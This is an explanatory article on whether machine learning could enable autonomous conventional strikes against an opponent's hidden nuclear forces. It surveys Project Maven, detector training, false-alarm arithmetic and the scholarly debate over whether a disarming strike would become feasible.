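# Limits of machine learning in autonomous conventional counterforce

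## Counterforce, autonomy and machine learning

Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, rather than on its cities. For most of the nuclear age, planners expected to use nuclear weapons for this, because only a nuclear explosion could destroy a target that a missile had missed by a wide margin. Conventional counterforce uses non-nuclear weapons instead. In autonomous conventional counterforce, machines find, select or engage the targets with little or no human decision-making. No government has publicly shown that it can do this against an opponent's hidden nuclear forces.

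Interest in autonomous conventional counterforce has grown with machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software can search far more satellite and drone imagery than a human staff could, and it can run on small computers aboard a drone or missile. Some analysts conclude that mobile missiles, and perhaps submarines, will no longer be able to hide. Others think the learning is the weak point, because examples are few, conditions change and the opponent uses deception. Another worry is what a government might do if it trusted these systems, whether or not they work.

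### Why nuclear states hide their weapons

A nuclear-armed state deters attack with its second-strike force, the part of its arsenal that could survive a first strike and retaliate. If two rivals each have such a force, and each knows that the other does, neither gains by striking first. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) credits this condition, known as mutually assured destruction, with part of the relative peace between nuclear powers in the twentieth century.

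How badly counterforce upsets deterrence depends on its aim. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to leave the opponent no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Damage limitation is a strike meant only to reduce the opponent's ability to retaliate, and US doctrine provides for it in case deterrence fails. Loss (2019), at the US nuclear-weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, explained in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* how much the two aims differ in what they require. Every warhead destroyed helps limit damage, but an attacker who wants to disarm the opponent has to be certain of destroying or disabling all of them, because one working warhead could still do unacceptable damage. A detector that is useful for damage limitation may therefore be nowhere near good enough for a disarming strike.

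Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's short version of the article, names the protections that planners have relied on: hardening (silos and bunkers), concealment (moving and hiding) and redundancy (having many weapons of several kinds). Hardening has lost the most effectiveness. A silo cannot move, and the opponent knows where it is. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

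This makes it appealing to put missiles on the road or under water. A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour and survives by being somewhere the attacker does not expect. A missile submarine survives the same way but has far more room to hide. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that US submarines can patrol an area of almost 300 million square kilometres while staying in range of Russia.

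### What changes when the warhead is not nuclear

An attacker with nuclear weapons can tolerate some doubt about where a launcher is, because it can fire a barrage of enough warheads to cover every place the launcher could have reached by the time they arrive. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a barrage takes several warheads, and up to a dozen, for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can switch roads or leave them. The method is extravagant and would be terrible for anyone living nearby.

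Conventional explosives do not allow such a substitution. The warhead has to go off within metres, or at most tens of metres, of the launcher, so the attacker needs the launcher's position at the moment of impact rather than half an hour earlier. Firing from close by helps, as does sending the weapon new coordinates in flight. But an opponent can try to jam or falsify those updates, which is why the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them. The main military argument for autonomy here rests on the remaining option, which is to give the weapon its own sensor to look for the launcher when it arrives.

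A conventional strike lets the attacker kill fewer people than a nuclear one would. Loss points out that leaders who expected fewer casualties might be readier to strike a nuclear arsenal. The difference is smaller for the state under attack, because it loses its deterrent either way and may be unable to tell what the warhead contains while the missile is in the air. The United States gave up a plan to put conventional warheads on Trident, its submarine-launched missile, over the concern that somebody might mistake one for a nuclear attack.

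### The steps of an attack

Whatever the warhead, an attack on a mobile target runs through the same steps: find, identify, track, strike and assess.

Finding a launcher means detecting that something is there. Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which Fetter and Sankaran estimate occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but used to be very expensive. They cite a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study, which estimated that a constellation of 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and would image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. A Finnish company now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each covers much less ground, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch the surface persistently.

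The attacker must next identify the vehicle, for example by distinguishing a launcher from a fuel tanker. It must then track that same vehicle from one observation to the next, and a gap in coverage while the vehicle passes through a tunnel or a forest can force the attacker to start again. The strike has to arrive while the track is still good, and a disarming strike has to reach all the launchers at nearly the same time, before any crew can fire. The last step is to assess whether the explosion destroyed a launcher or something that looked like one, which is difficult. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about eighty of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but a later official survey could not confirm any of them.

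A launcher survives if any step before the assessment fails. Suppose that finding, identifying, tracking and striking each succeed nine times in ten, independently of one another. The attacker then destroys about two launchers in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Better identification software raises only one of these four probabilities, although software that also speeds up the search can help tracking and striking by saving time.

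### Where machine learning enters

Horowitz and colleagues describe two possible uses of the technology against nuclear forces. Algorithms could sift large amounts of surveillance data to locate and track launchers and submarines, with people acting on the results. Autonomous vehicles with conventional weapons could also shadow nuclear-armed submarines and attack them. The track record for these two uses is very uneven.

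The US military already uses software to sift data for human analysts on a large scale, through Project Maven. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded the project in April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The department had more drone video than its analysts could watch, and the team's first task was to automate part of the viewing in the campaign against the Islamic State. Work told the team to organise the labelling of data, obtain or write the algorithms, find the computers to run them and fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The software would detect and classify objects in the video and alert an analyst.

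The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A few months later its chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, described its aims in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The immediate focus was 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

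Maven now handles far more than drone video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The platform now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Detectors trained on millions of labelled images mark possible targets, and another component proposes a weapon for each. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, called Maven the primary AI operating system of the US military, which had carried out thousands of strikes against Iran in the previous three weeks. Palantir maintains that people still select and approve the targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), published in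 September, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones for analysing data. Harper (2026) reported the same month that *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Tom's Hardware had put active users at just over 20,000 in March, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

All this is weaker evidence about counterforce than its size suggests. The best-known figure, an official's statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, measures speed, not how many of the recommendations are right. And neither the Islamic State nor Iran had nuclear weapons to hide. A US research effort that Reuters uncovered in 2018, and that Fetter and Sankaran describe, is more relevant. It aimed to train algorithms to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary was preparing a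 nuclear missile launch, and to help track and target the missiles in a crisis. The effort was an experiment, and its existence is better evidence that the United States wanted this capability than that it had it.

In the other role, the model runs on board the weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists such systems and their status in public records up to 2024. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has some AI-based targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine. The Turkish Kargu and the Ukrainian Saker Scout are also listed as deployed. At sea, the American Orca, a long-range submarine drone, and Triton, a smaller craft for surveillance and anti-submarine work, had only reached the demonstration stage.

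Autonomy is older than any of these. Israel's Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, follows simple rules to fly towards radar emissions. Such a weapon can't home in on a mobile launcher that keeps its transmitters off. To find that launcher, a weapon has to recognise its shape, heat or radar image, the kind of task engineers now give to machine learning. Some existing munitions do something similar near a front line, but munitions that do it deep inside a nuclear power's territory, against its most closely guarded vehicles, are still a projection, as are drones that trail missile submarines on patrol.

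### How a detector learns

Both roles depend on a detector, a model trained to mark objects of a given kind in images or other sensor data. Building one starts with labelled examples, which people make by drawing a box around each object of interest in thousands or millions of images and recording what it is.

The model is usually a neural network, a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and turns the result into one output that feeds the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. During training, a program shows the network an image, compares the answer with the label and computes an error. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where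 *L* is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats these steps many times. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of AlexNet, an influential image classifier whose training runs through 1.28 million images 90 times.

The network learns whatever patterns separate the labelled launchers from everything else in the training images, without being given a definition of a launcher. Its developers hope that the same patterns hold in new images, and they check by testing the network on labelled examples that they kept out of the training.

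A trained detector gives each candidate object a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. With a low threshold, the detector catches nearly every launcher but also flags many lorries that resemble one. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but makes the detector miss more launchers. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better model or better data.

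The right setting depends on whether the alarm goes to an analyst or directly to a munition. A false alarm takes perhaps a minute of an analyst's time, but a munition that acts on its own detector may destroy a civilian vehicle, such as a milk tanker, and then be unavailable to strike the launcher.

### Fifty launchers among 100,000 vehicles

In a hypothetical case, a country has 50 mobile launchers, and 100,000 other vehicles are moving about in the same region. The attacker's detector examines every vehicle once. Its recall, the share of launchers it finds, is 95 per cent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of other vehicles it wrongly marks as launchers, is 0.1 per cent.

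On average, then, the detector finds 47.5 launchers and misses 2.5. It also raises 100 false alarms (0.001 × 100,000), which makes 147.5 alarms in all. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are real targets:

precision = 47.5 / (47.5 + 100) ≈ 32 per cent

Two out of three alarms are false, although the detector is wrong about only one ordinary vehicle in a thousand. There is no contradiction in this. The false-alarm rate is a share of the 100,000 other vehicles, whereas precision is a share of the alarms, and ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers by 2,000 to one. That lopsidedness also makes plain "accuracy" a useless measure. The detector classifies about 99.9 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but a device that never raised an alarm would score 99.95 per cent and find nothing. (When the same rarity affects the training data, engineers call it class imbalance.)

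The table shows what might happen if the attacker moved the threshold. The stricter and looser settings are as invented as the original.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 80% | 0.01% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Original | 95% | 0.1% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 32% |
| Looser | 99% | 1% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5% |

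The invented case favours the attacker in several ways. The detector sees every vehicle, there are no decoys, and each vehicle has only one chance to set off a false alarm, whereas real surveillance would look repeatedly. The case also assumes little traffic per launcher. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a false-alarm rate of only 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That would require roughly a million chances of a false alarm for each launcher, 500 times as many as in the invented case, where the same rate produces ten false alarms in total.

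## The view that a disarming strike stays out of reach

Some analysts accept that machine learning will make launchers easier to find but still expect a disarming strike to remain out of reach, because the launchers that a detector misses can retaliate. Loss and Johnson (2019) gave this view a technical basis in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* They expected AI to modestly improve the search for hidden nuclear forces but not to change the logic of deterrence. Johnson was a doctoral candidate in computer science who had worked at Livermore, Loss's laboratory. Eleven days later, Loss made the case at greater length in his Livermore paper, which drew much of its technical material from *MAD in an AI Future?* (2019), a paper Johnson had written for the laboratory.

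### The argument in five premises

Loss and Johnson do not number their steps, but the argument comes down to these:

1. A disarming strike has to be nearly perfect, since the prospect of one surviving warhead is enough to deter it.
2. The data are poor. Photographs of lorries are plentiful and photographs of launchers are scarce, so a detector can score well by calling nearly everything a lorry. Artificial launcher images reduce the misses but add false alarms. Besides, a flat grid of pixels does not record what a vehicle is for.
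3. No algorithm can make up for poor data. Some error always remains, no single method is best at everything, and harder problems demand exponentially more computing.
4. The opponent adapts. It can hide its launchers, change how they look or tamper with the training data.
5. Nobody can rehearse the strike. It happens once, and a simulation is no substitute for the real opponent.

If all five hold, a detector could perform very well and still give a leader no good reason to believe it had found everything.

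Loss used the argument against Lieber and Press, who had modelled how much of North Korea's road network American satellites and drones could watch. Their model treats a launcher as found once a sensor has covered it. Loss objects that this leaves out the work of identifying a target from raw sensor data, which he expects to be difficult for both analysts and software.

The premise about algorithms is the weakest of the five and also the most ambitious, since it is supposed to follow from theory and so hold whatever engineers invent next.

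### How close to perfect

A disarming strike must be nearly perfect. If the attacker destroys each of the invented country's 50 mobile launchers with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all of them is *p*⁵⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
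| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker who wants to be 95 per cent sure of destroying every launcher therefore has to succeed against each one 999 times in 1,000. That figure covers finding, identifying, tracking and striking the launcher. If these four steps are equally reliable, each can fail only about once in 4,000 attempts.

Real failures would be correlated. A type of camouflage net that defeats the detector in one place will probably defeat it across the country. For a given average failure rate, this correlation raises the chance of destroying the whole force above the figure in the table, but a strike that does fail may miss a large part of the force.

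Not everyone accepts perfection as the standard. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who with Nikita Lalwani has made a more recent version of the case, described the dispute in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve little, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Winter-Levy regards the choice between these views as a political one, which no detector can settle. Loss and Johnson allow that a leader might judge an imperfect capability good enough, especially a leader with too much faith in missile defence. Their standard of perfection is sound for a disarming strike, but it is much less reassuring if a leader would settle for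 damage limitation.

### What the theory rules out

The premise about algorithms rests on three standard ideas in machine learning and the travelling salesman problem. The mathematics is sound in all four cases, but it doesn't prove enough to support the argument.

The bias-variance trade-off concerns two ways for a model to go wrong. Bias is error from a model too simple to capture the real pattern. Variance is error from fitting the accidents of one set of training examples, so that another set would have produced a different model. For a model that predicts a number, the average squared error on a given input has three parts:

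expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Loss and Johnson argue that attempts to reduce a model's bias generally raise its variance, and vice versa, and that some error is irreducible. This irreducible error is noise, which no model can remove because the input doesn't determine it.

The formula does not give the size of the remaining error. The attacker might miss one launcher in five or one in 50,000, and the table above shows how much the outcome depends on that rate. The minimum error also changes with the sensor. If a launcher and a crane look identical under tarpaulins, no software can tell them apart from the photograph, but a radar or heat image might show a difference. Some improvements also reduce bias or variance without increasing the other. Extra training examples can reduce variance without adding bias, and very large neural networks often do well on new images even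 after fitting their training images exactly, which one would not expect from the textbook trade-off. The attacker can also lower the detector's threshold to miss fewer launchers in exchange for more false alarms.

The claim that no algorithm outperforms all others on all problems is based on the no-free-lunch theorem. Loss cites the version that the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996, which proves that no learning method beats another on unseen examples when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose, for example, that a detector has to classify three new vehicles, each of which is either a launcher or not. If all eight possible combinations are equally likely, whatever the vehicles look like, then every rule for guessing gets an average of one and a half vehicles right, the same as tossing a coin.

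But the average includes every imaginary world in which a vehicle's appearance is unrelated to its type. In the actual world, vehicles with the same long chassis and missile canister tend to be the same type, and a method that uses this will do better than chance. If the theorem ruled out a good launcher detector, it would also rule out handwriting recognition, which machines can already do. An attacker also needs only a good enough algorithm, not the best possible one.

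Loss quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who observed in 1989 that a network does well on real problems only if its designers build in some knowledge of the task. An opponent that keeps its launchers secret denies the designers that knowledge. This point is still useful, but it depends on secrecy, which varies. Winter-Levy noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that China parades many of its launchers through Beijing, and that anyone can look up their weight and speed.

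The third idea is the curse of dimensionality, the problems that arise as the number of measured features grows. If each feature has ten possible values, two features allow 100 combinations and six allow a million, so a fixed number of examples soon covers almost none of them. Distances between random points also become nearly equal, which makes it hard to tell which of two pictures a third more closely resembles. Loss and Johnson infer that sharper or three-dimensional images would need exponentially more memory and running time, and that similar pictures would seem less alike.

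That would follow if pictures were random dots, but real pictures occupy a tiny and orderly part of the space of possible ones. This is why AlexNet could learn in 2012 to classify colour images from 1.28 million examples, even though an image only 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. Pedro Domingos calls this partial remedy the "blessing of non-uniformity" in the same 2012 article that Loss cites on the curse. The claim about computing is also wrong, at least for convolutional networks, the standard type for images in 2019. Doubling the resolution in both directions gives four times as many pixels and roughly four times the work, so covering a whole country takes a lot of computing, but the amount does not grow exponentially.

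### The salesman's route

Loss and Johnson use the travelling-salesman problem to show why AI solutions often do not scale up. A salesman has to visit every city on a list and return home by the shortest route. Ten cities allow 3,628,800 orderings, which a desktop computer can check in seconds. Sixty cities allow more orderings than there are atoms in the known universe. For 120 cities, a computer with one processor for each of those atoms, each testing a trillion routes a second, would need longer than the age of the universe to check every route.

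The arithmetic is correct, but it measures the computation needed to try every route, which no serious solver does. An exact solver calculates a minimum length for a family of routes, such as all those that go directly from Hamburg to Munich. If that minimum exceeds the length of a route it has already found, it discards the family without examining each route. Martin Grötschel used this general approach in 1977 to solve a problem with 120 West German cities and prove that no shorter tour existed. By 2006, a team led by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook had solved one with 85,900 locations.

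Despite these successes, no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every list of cities, and a solver may take much longer on one list than on another of the same size. But the number of possible answers is a poor guide to how long a computer needs to find the right one.

The travelling salesman problem is also a poor model of detection. A detector examines each image separately, so doubling the number of images roughly doubles the computing. Planning flights for a few hundred search drones would be much closer to the salesman problem, but a route a few per cent longer than the shortest would usually be good enough.

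So the theory does not rule out algorithms compensating for poor data. But software cannot recover what the sensors never recorded, and imaging sensors record nothing of a launcher inside a tunnel.

### What later systems have overtaken

Loss and Johnson also wrote that AI image recognition at the time struggled to infer an object's function from its appearance, could not learn rich concepts from a few examples and could not easily transfer knowledge from one area to another. As general statements, these claims are much less accurate today.

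One early sign was CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021. Its developers trained it on 400 million internet pictures and their accompanying text instead of a fixed list of labelled objects. It could then sort photographs into categories described only in words. On ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, it matched a well-known older network without using any of the labelled training images. More recent models that handle both pictures and text make mistakes, but they can discuss what a photographed machine is for.

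Such a model may not be able to pick out a launcher in satellite images. CLIP's developers found it weak at classifying these images, which look little like the photographs people post online. A military user would still need suitable images and a way to check the results.

Even in 2019, the claim that a vehicle's structure need not reveal its function was doubtful for the largest launchers. Loss himself records that Russia's SS-27 missile is about 22 metres long and weighs 47 tonnes, and that North Korea's Hwasong-15 rides on a nine-axle vehicle that cannot cross much of the country's terrain. Few lorries have nine axles, but a launcher for a smaller missile, or one under a false body, is easier to mistake for another kind of vehicle.

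The premise about poor data therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Missing or falsified observations are as much of a problem as ever, although a shortage of labelled photographs matters less than it did because a model can learn a good deal about vehicles before it is trained on any images of launchers.

### More data and more fog

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, bases his case on the observations themselves. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) disputes a long line of predictions that computers would make the battlefield transparent. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book by Lin (2025), cites one from 1996. General Ronald Fogelman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, expected that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period has ended,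 and no state has demonstrated this ability against hidden nuclear forces.

Geist gives two reasons to expect such predictions to keep failing. The first is that some of the data will be false. The enemy may have planted a report, or a sensor may be faulty, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to discount. More data of the same doubtful quality cannot provide that theory, and a wrong theory makes the results worse.

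The other reason is computational complexity, or how much computing a problem requires as it grows. Many situations on the ground could have produced the same sensor readings. More readings rule out some of these situations, but each new reading also has to be reconciled with all the others, and Geist argues that this work can grow faster than any supply of computers.

Tracking is an example of what he means. Suppose one satellite image shows ten similar lorries and another, an hour later, shows ten again. There are 3,628,800 ways to match the first ten with the second, the same number as for the salesman's ten cities. Standard algorithms quickly find the most plausible match between two images, but for three or more, nobody knows an exact method that is fast in every case.

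Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to this part of it. The result holds for the worst possible battlefield, and the ones commanders actually face may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly optimal answer with a small fraction of the computation, if the designers' simplifying assumptions are right. Winter-Levy, who shares Geist's conclusion about deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would call such problems intractable for very advanced AI.

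Geist's point about false and missing data is stronger. If the ten lorries are indistinguishable, several matches fit the images equally well, and no amount of computing power could identify the correct one without more evidence.

An opponent can cause this deliberately, and Geist expects AI to help. A state could use AI to work out which decoys, movements and false signals would mislead a particular adversary. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sums up his argument by describing AI as a "fog of war machine".

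The defender can also prepare better than the attacker. As Lin explains, the defender knows its own launchers and can test a series of countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will face. Past contests have followed this pattern. When radar exposed bombers, for example, their crews flew low, jammed the signals and released clouds of metal strips called chaff.

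None of this guarantees that hiding will always improve faster than finding. Loss, who also expects a disarming strike to stay out of reach, thinks the balance is likely to shift towards great powers when they face an opponent as weak as North Korea, because they have far more money and because any leader in sensing has to learn how sensors can be defeated. The argument that concealment will keep working is therefore stronger for Russia or China than for a small nuclear state.

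### The case without the theorems

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, reach the same conclusion as Loss and Johnson without relying on theorems or on any particular weakness of image recognition. They accept that AI could search and combine data from satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and human sources, and that this would make mobile missiles easier to track. But they doubt that an attacker could find the launcher under a bridge and the submarine amid the noise of the ocean, then destroy hundreds of targets on land, in the air and at sea simultaneously. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the attack.

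The countermeasures they list are mostly cheap. A state could hang nets over roads, build decoys, transmit less or drive its launchers faster. Doubling a launcher's speed doubles the stretch of road a barrage must cover, and in open country it quadruples the area. Most public models of an attack on mobile launchers assume a nuclear barrage, Winter-Levy said in the interview, and in those models AI helps by shrinking the area to bombard. A conventional attacker gains less from a smaller area unless the search locates the launcher itself.

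A disarming strike also requires leaders to trust the system's output. Lalwani asked the 80,000 Hours audience to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test that claim before the strike. The system would show the launchers it had found but not those it had missed, so nobody could measure its recall, the share of all launchers it had found, without an independent count.

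This version of the view rests on the claims that a disarming strike must be nearly perfect, that the opponent can adapt and that the attacker cannot rehearse. All three still hold despite advances in image recognition since 2019, because none depends on how well a detector performs on clear images. The claim about adaptation is the most vulnerable to further progress in AI, because adapting takes time.

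In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy recalled that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for some of the time between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Soviets were somewhat slow to respond. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole force at once, but the episode shows that a defender can fall behind for years. Very rapid progress in AI could produce another such period, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani think governments should take that possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

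A period in which a disarming strike was possible would be particularly hard to notice if it came about through better software. An opponent can see new satellites and can probably detect a large network of underwater sensors, but it may see nothing if the attacker only gets better at analysing data it already collects. However, armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, and would have good reason to be slow with this one. A threatened state can also build decoys and hang nets over its roads before it has proof of a breakthrough.

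## The view that nuclear forces are at risk anyway

Other analysts think nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable even if machine learning has most of the weaknesses that Loss and Johnson describe. They argue that an attacker can find launchers by means other than recognising them in images, and may not need to find every one. Lieber and Press published the best-known case for this view in the spring of 2017, as the Pentagon was founding Project Maven. They rely mainly on better sensors and more accurate weapons, and treat AI as one of several technologies that add to their effect.

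### Covering North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press used North Korea as an example. Its air force is outdated and its submarines are built for coastal defence, so it relies on land-based missiles, most of them on mobile launchers. In peacetime the warheads are probably stored underground. In a crisis the launchers would disperse, and Lieber and Press asked how much of the road network American sensors could monitor.

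Loss reports a finding that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously.

The drones' continuous coverage matters more than the extra seven percentage points. Fifty evenly spaced satellite passes a day would come about 29 minutes apart, long enough for a launcher to drive almost 20 kilometres, so satellites alone would keep losing a launcher that a drone could follow. But four of the drones would have to survive over hostile territory throughout the search.

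Coverage of 97 per cent could also miss some launchers. If ten launchers were at random points on the network, the chance that the sensors covered all ten would be about 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰). For fifty launchers, it would be about 22 per cent. These chances would be lower if crews knew where the gaps were, because they would head for them.

Loss correctly objects that Lieber and Press assume the attacker will recognise whatever its sensors cover. Their percentages are therefore an upper limit on what these sensors could find. Lieber and Press themselves concede, in the Belfer Center version of their article, that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". Ludvik (2017), in a favourable review, points to a footnote in which they admit that the North Korean results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. He also notes that their evidence on submarines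 comes from the Cold War, because current data are secret, so that part of the argument is partly speculative.

The sensors, at least, have become much easier to buy. Fetter and Sankaran report that the world launched about 100 satellites a year in 2000–2010 and more than 2,800 in 2023. Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The American company Planet uses 21 small satellites to photograph a chosen place six times a day on average, and plans to do so up to 30 times a day. Planet's satellites carry cameras, not radar, but a constellation of 20 radar satellites now looks affordable for a great power too.

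### Listening for launchers

An attacker can also look for a launcher's radio traffic. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence was much better at finding Soviet mobile missiles than most scholars believed. The Soviet SS-25, a long-range missile carried by road, moved with a command vehicle, a supply vehicle, a fuel tanker and at least one guard vehicle, and their crews had reasons to talk to one another and to headquarters.

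If a launcher's crew reports its position as a code word, analysts who have followed the unit for months may know which launch site the word stands for. They can then locate the launcher precisely without any image. They can also trace the radio signal, though satellites working alone narrow its source only to an area several kilometres across. Maps also help, because a missile weighing more than 100 tons can travel only on certain roads.

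How well this worked is uncertain. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, cut two pages on its work against mobile missiles from a history it later declassified. Long and Green therefore rely on suggestive evidence, such as a Russian officer's reference to Western press reports that the United States had located Soviet missile trains from their coded radio signals. The method also takes years of mapping before a crisis, and an opponent can spoil it by changing its codes or habits.

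Most of this evidence concerns nuclear attack, which can tolerate a larger error in the target's location. A conventional attacker who has narrowed a launcher's location to an area several kilometres wide would still have to search that area with a drone. The smaller search area would help a great deal, because the drone's detector would have far fewer ordinary vehicles to mistake for a launcher.

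### A brief opportunity

Zachary Kallenborn replied to Loss and Johnson later in 2019 in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, published in War on the Rocks. He accepted that launcher images are scarce and algorithms imperfect, but objected that armed forces would never use the software by itself. Cheap autonomous drones could collect some of the missing images. When the software flagged a possible launcher, analysts could check other images or send another drone to look.

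His example of data collection was the numerous drones that witnesses had reported over the naval base at Bangor, in Washington State, where eight Trident submarines are stationed. Nobody had publicly identified the operators, but an adversary could use such flights to film the submarines and note when each one sailed. The sailing time alone would narrow the search. A submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour is within 480 kilometres of port a day later, so the search area is at most about 720,000 square kilometres. After ten days it is roughly 70 million square kilometres, so the searcher has to find the submarine early.

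These remedies vary in strength. Flying a drone near a base in the United States is easier than flying one near a Chinese or North Korean garrison. Kallenborn concedes that checking an alarm takes time. The launcher may move before the check is finished. He also hoped quantum computers would help, but he based this on a Google machine that could do only one specialised calculation.

His more important argument is that an attacker can wait for a day when it knows where the whole force is, and strike then. Suppose that an opponent has ten launchers and that the attacker knows where each one is 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On a given day, the chance of knowing all ten locations is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If each day is also independent of the one before, the chance of at least one such day in a month is about 97 per cent. With fifty launchers, the chance of at least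 one such day in a month would be about one in 2,300.

Real launchers would be harder to find, because one that is in a tunnel today will probably be there tomorrow and may be missing from the attacker's map for weeks. The attacker also has to recognise when its map is complete. If it is tracking ten launchers and knows that there are exactly ten, it has good reason for confidence, provided that none is a decoy, but it has much less reason if its estimates of the force range from eight to fourteen.

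Kallenborn worried that in a crisis, neither government could tell whether the other had an opportunity to threaten its nuclear forces with AI. He did not think AI would threaten those forces from day to day.

### A large lead in AI

Hiding places and decoys protect a nuclear force only if the defender can keep improving them as fast as the attacker learns to defeat them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could win this race. He is writing about a nuclear first strike, but much of the argument concerns finding weapons and would apply to a conventional one. In his account, the attacker has to meet six requirements at once:

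- prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires as soon as its sensors detect an attack
- find every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes
- find the mobile launchers and keep track of them long enough to hit them
- destroy every silo, which takes almost a direct hit
- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons and kill civilians on a vast scale

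Pimpale thinks all these requirements are physically possible to meet, and that they have protected nuclear forces because meeting them all costs too much. He suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could do enough research, engineering and administration to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. He illustrates the effect with missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can afford to add missiles faster than the attacker adds interceptors. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the defender's missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker gains the advantage.

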